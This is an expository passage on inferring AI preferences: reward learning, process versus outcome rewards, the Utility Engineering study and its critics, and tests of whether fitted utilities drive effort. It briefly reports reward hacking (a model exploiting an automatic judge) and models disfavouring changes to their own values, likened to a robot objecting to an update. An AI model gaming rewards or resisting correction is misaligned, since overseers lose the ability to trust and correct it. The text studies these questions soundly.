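An earlier proposal, by Knox and colleagues, scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available. This takes the future into account but assumes that the person understands the environment. Suppose she chooses A because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps round. An agent that models the grid correctly, and assumes that she does too, will conclude that something on the left is valuable. Under the bootstrapped model, the computer fits the rewards and V separately, so her mistake can go into V, as an inflated estimate for the left edge, and leave the rewards correct.

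Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over lotteries of endless runs. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the endless future she imagines after it. Then, if a reward function and V together fit all her choices between clips, that reward function ranks endless runs as she does. The method also recovers suitable rewards if people judge clips by partial return, but a model based on partial return generally fails if people consider the future.

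The proof requires the person to imagine a future in which nothing in a clip permanently changes how often each state occurs. This excludes anyone who thinks a smashed robot will stay smashed forever while an undamaged one may keep working, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the clips that matter most for safety.

### Marks for the answer, marks for the working

A language model that solves a maths problem produces a trajectory of written steps. Its developers can reward the final answer (an outcome reward) or each step (a process reward). An outcome reward is easy to compute when a program can check the answer, and Levine notes that training with such checks has become a standard way to improve models at maths and coding. But a solution with two sign errors that cancel out still earns the full outcome reward.

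A process reward can catch both errors, but as with the clips, a marker can score a step for being correct or for making the right answer more likely. Suppose each correct step earns 0.1 and the right answer earns 1. A five-step solution then earns 1.5, while thirty correct but pointless steps with no answer at the end earn 3. Suppose instead that each step earns the amount by which it changes the chance of a right answer. A step that raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.7 then earns 0.3, and a pointless one earns nothing. Over the whole solution these changes add up to the final result minus the initial chance, as in potential-based shaping, so adding pointless steps doesn't increase the total reward.

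In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding final answers with rewarding reasoning steps on school maths problems. The two methods produced about as many right answers, and rewarding only final answers required less labelling. But getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps, or a learned model that imitated such feedback. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a version of its R1 model trained by rewarding correct final answers and a required format. The model's score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, partly because correct steps were hard to identify and partly because the model could learn to exploit an automatic judge.

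These experiments measured accuracy, which is weak evidence about preferences, because a model that ranks right answers above wrong ones and acts on that ranking can score the same as a model that has only learned to calculate well.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

One way to look for a model's preferences is to ask it to choose between outcomes. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a ten per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They generally asked each question ten times in each order, because some models favour one of the letters.

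The answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome x as a random number with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2, it does so only 69 per cent of the time.

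In the default procedure, the model compares roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. If the fitted utilities predict answers left out of the fit, the preferences have the structure of a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of such answers for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. The fit was generally better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Circular preferences also became rarer with scale, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models.

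More capable models also matched expected utility more closely. When an option was a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the utility fitted to the gamble was closer to the average of its outcomes' utilities. The same trend appeared when the models supplied the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over the individual candidates.

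Some of these preferences were less orderly. When asked to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum in one to sixty months, GPT-4o discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, as human choices often do. Unlike an agent with a constant discount factor, an agent that applied this curve afresh each day would change its mind as a payment came closer.

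None of the 500 outcomes specifies a complete end state or a complete trajectory. "You receive a kayak" describes one event, and spending three hours on an infographic is only part of a trajectory. Both leave the rest of the world unspecified, so two models may rank the same sentences differently because they fill in the missing details differently.

### Do the means get their value from the ends?

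An agent that works backward from possible endings values an intermediate state by the endings it may lead to. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this with 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. In one kind of case, the first starting state leads to the good ending with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2. If the good ending has utility 1 and the bad one 0, the starting states should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2.

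For each scenario, the researchers chose utilities for the two endings so that such averages fit the model's ratings as closely as possible, then measured the remaining error. The error was substantially lower in larger models. It stayed high when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as by assuming that working hard makes promotion less likely.

That is what we would expect if a model values hard work because it leads to promotion. But a model could also have learned from its training text how much people like each of them, and repeat both ratings without deriving one from the other. Since people value hard work partly for its results, copied ratings would show the same pattern. To tell the two explanations apart, one could describe an invented world where the usual links between means and ends don't hold, and see whether the model's ratings of the means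 change.

A further test used open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This test goes beyond choosing between two letters and is the closest the study comes to measuring behaviour, but the models only had to state what they would do in a hypothetical situation.

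In the larger models examined, a linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity almost as well as the full fit. In the smallest model examined, the formula's accuracy was near chance. So the larger networks contain information about utility, but this doesn't establish that they use it to make decisions.

Fairly little training can change the ratings. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 10,000 questions to answer as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. After training, it chose its top-rated option in 30.0 per cent of open questions, compared with 36.6 per cent before, so the new ratings carried over to its free answers about as well as the old ones had.

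Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tended to give low ratings to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. Models moderately liked other kinds of power, regardless of their size. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences were reversed. This resembles the coffee robot's objection to a software update, but the models were only answering a questionnaire, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the answers aren't evidence of models actively resisting changes to their values.

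### Thirty dollars or a life

The most widely discussed claim in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked it to make that trade. The researchers asked it to choose between saving various numbers of people from various countries, fitted utilities to the answers, and drew a curve for each country X:

U(N people from X) = a · ln N + b

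The exchange rate comes from finding how many people from one country have the same utility as a given number from another. If two countries have the same slope a, the rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a, so small differences in utility can produce large rates. With a slope of 0.2, a difference of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, and half that difference gives about three to one. A modest change in the answers would therefore cut the rate by two-thirds without changing the order of the countries.

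One critic reran part of the study with the published code and found that wording had this kind of effect. In one question, GPT-4o-mini could choose between a stranger being saved from a terminal illness and receiving $30. It chose the money 68 per cent of the time when the life was option A, but almost always chose the life when the order was reversed. Averaging over both orders would give a preference for the life of about 66 per cent, which looks like near-indifference.

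When the critic asked for reasons, GPT-4o-mini replied that $30 would be a direct and tangible benefit. It seemed to be comparing two pieces of news instead of deciding whether somebody lived. The critic then spelled out the alternative in each option, so that taking the $30 meant the person died. The model now chose the life more than 99.9 per cent of the time, whichever option came first. The same change to the questions about groups of people made the preferences of both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini between nationalities and religions much weaker.

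The paper's first author replied that when he tried the $30 question himself, the model always saved the life. He added that sums of money came near the bottom of the ranking in that experiment, so they hardly affected the exchange rates. This weakens the $30 example but doesn't explain why the preferences between nationalities shrank.

Mazeika and colleagues had run checks in which they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options, rephrased the question and put it in the middle of long software engineering tasks. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated. These checks kept the meaning of the question constant, whereas the critic changed how a model could reasonably interpret it. Both results can be right, since the utilities are stable under changes of style but their sizes depend on how the model interprets the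 options.

A model's utilities also depend on the character it is told to play. When the researchers told a model to answer as a particular American politician, its utilities changed accordingly. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The same network can evidently produce many different rankings, so a utility function fitted to its usual answers may describe the character it plays by default.

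The word "you" causes a similar problem. The paper reported that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued extra years of healthy life much more highly for "you" than for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The model may have taken the plain "you" to mean a person. It is also unclear what a year of healthy life would mean for a language model.

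### When "it depends" is an allowed answer

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" cannot report that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often express a lack of preference by always picking the same letter, whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over both orders of presenting the outcomes turns such answers into an even split, which the fit treats as indifference. But an agent with a gap in its preferences, like the woman choosing between Lisbon and Oslo, might also produce an even split.

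*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 language models give neutral answers, either that two options were equal or that it depended. When the models stated their preferences in general terms, between 48.2 and 100 per cent of their answers were neutral. The pattern varied a lot between models. Llama models mostly chose one option, Gemma-3-4B called the options equal in about 70 per cent of cases, and Qwen-3-8B mostly answered that it depended. Some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all the concrete scenarios meant to reveal their preferences.

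The answer "equal" sounds like indifference, while "it depends" sounds more like a preferential gap or a request for more information. A stronger test would improve one option slightly and ask again. An indifferent agent would then prefer the improved option, but an agent with a preferential gap might still prefer neither. Forced choices could reveal the difference if the experimenters included enough of these small improvements. Thornley's shutdown proposal depends on agents having preferential gaps that remain after such improvements.

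Numerical judgements can be less consistent than choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied programs that use a language model to estimate how much a particular person would pay for something. If the model estimates that she would pay $30 for a kettle and $50 for a toaster, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to swap the kettle for the toaster. Ford and colleagues developed tests for such mismatches and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. These judgements were about somebody else's preferences, so they don't contradict the results for the models' own choices. But a model that ranks things consistently may not put consistent numbers on them.

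### A better essay for a better cause

If fitted utilities describe a model's goals, the model should put more effort into achieving outcomes with higher utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities for each model in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model in every area.

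The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The researchers framed each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. They gave each model the same task twice, once with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once with one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

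| What differed between the two prompts | How often the predicted text won |
|---|---|
| A highly rated outcome against a poorly rated one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% |

The figure in the top row is indistinguishable from chance. The highly rated outcome did not reliably lead to better work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas an appeal for effort did in 25. Larger gaps in utility had no effect, and letting the models reason before writing an essay didn't help. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

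The models did respond to one kind of consequence, the sponsor funding something harmful. Excluding refusals, the texts they wrote in that case won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts for which the prompt named no cause. The researchers chose these harmful causes because training had probably taught the models to avoid them, without fitting any utilities to them.

It is tempting to conclude that the fitted utilities have nothing to do with motivation, but an expected utility maximiser might behave in the same way. What it gains by writing a better essay is

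(increase in the chance that the outcome happens) × (utility of the outcome)

If a model believes the sponsor is fictional, the first factor is zero and the model has no reason to try harder, however much it values the outcome. The response to harmful causes suggests that the models didn't simply ignore the sponsor, though a trained reluctance to help with anything harmful could produce the same response even if they believed the sponsor was fictional. An appeal for effort can work whatever the models believe about the sponsor, because they have learned to follow instructions. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against assuming that a fitted utility will act as an incentive, but weaker evidence against the models having preferences about outcomes they believe they can affect. The experiment also didn't test the most capable models of the time.

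Other behaviour seems to follow stated preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Katarina Slama and colleagues found in 2026 that preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. Recommending a charity is similar to choosing between two outcomes, so the same ranking may well guide both. But for the ranking to affect how well a model writes an essay for a charity's benefit, it would have to influence something other than a choice between charities.

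### How well does a utility function predict a system?

Fernandez proposed calling a system goal-directed if treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the best way to predict it. The larger language models meet this standard fairly well when judged by their answers to questionnaires. A fit for 500 outcomes uses a mean and a variance for each, about 1,000 numbers in all, and can predict most answers to nearly 125,000 questions. The fit is therefore much shorter than the list of answers it predicts, whereas the utility function for the twitching robot only listed what the robot did. But the same 1,000 numbers may be useless for predicting how well the model writes an essay. Because the measure gives a different result for each kind of behaviour, a single score for how goal-directed a model is would leave out most of what we want to know.

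Researchers can also estimate a model's preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fifteen choice tests for checking whether the preferences they reveal match those inferred from how a model plays strategic games. It assumes that a model usually favours options with higher utility, with some randomness, but occasionally picks an option without regard to utility. An observer who treats every choice as evidence of a preference may mistake such a lapse for an odd preference.

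Changing the environment is a more demanding test. Levine gives the example of a thermostat that has been wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. As the room gets colder, the thermostat keeps calling for more heat, and the air conditioner makes the room colder still. An agent that wanted a warm room and knew about the new wiring would stop. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent chooses nearly optimally under a wide range of such changes, anyone who knows its utility function can use its choices to work out an approximate causal model of the parts of its environment relevant to that utility.

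The problem is harder when we don't know the utility function, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. At the junction with the blurred camera, the coffee robot took the fast route only if it believed the probability of a clear corridor was at least 0.64. It gave a spill utility 0.4 and believed that the slow route delivered the coffee 80 per cent of the time. A second robot might give a spill utility 0.6 and believe that the slow route works 85 per cent of the time. Its fast route is worth 0.67 + 0.28b, where b is the probability that the corridor is clear, so it also switches routes when b is 0.18 ÷ 0.28, or about 0.64. We could not tell which robot minded spills more, however long we watched them at this junction.

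We could tell the two robots apart by fixing their beliefs. Suppose we convince both that the slow route now works exactly 82 per cent of the time. The first robot will then take the fast route only when b is above about 0.69, while the second will take it whenever b is above about 0.54. Experimenters usually have to convince a language model through the prompt, and a model that doubts the sponsor exists may also doubt the rest of the prompt.
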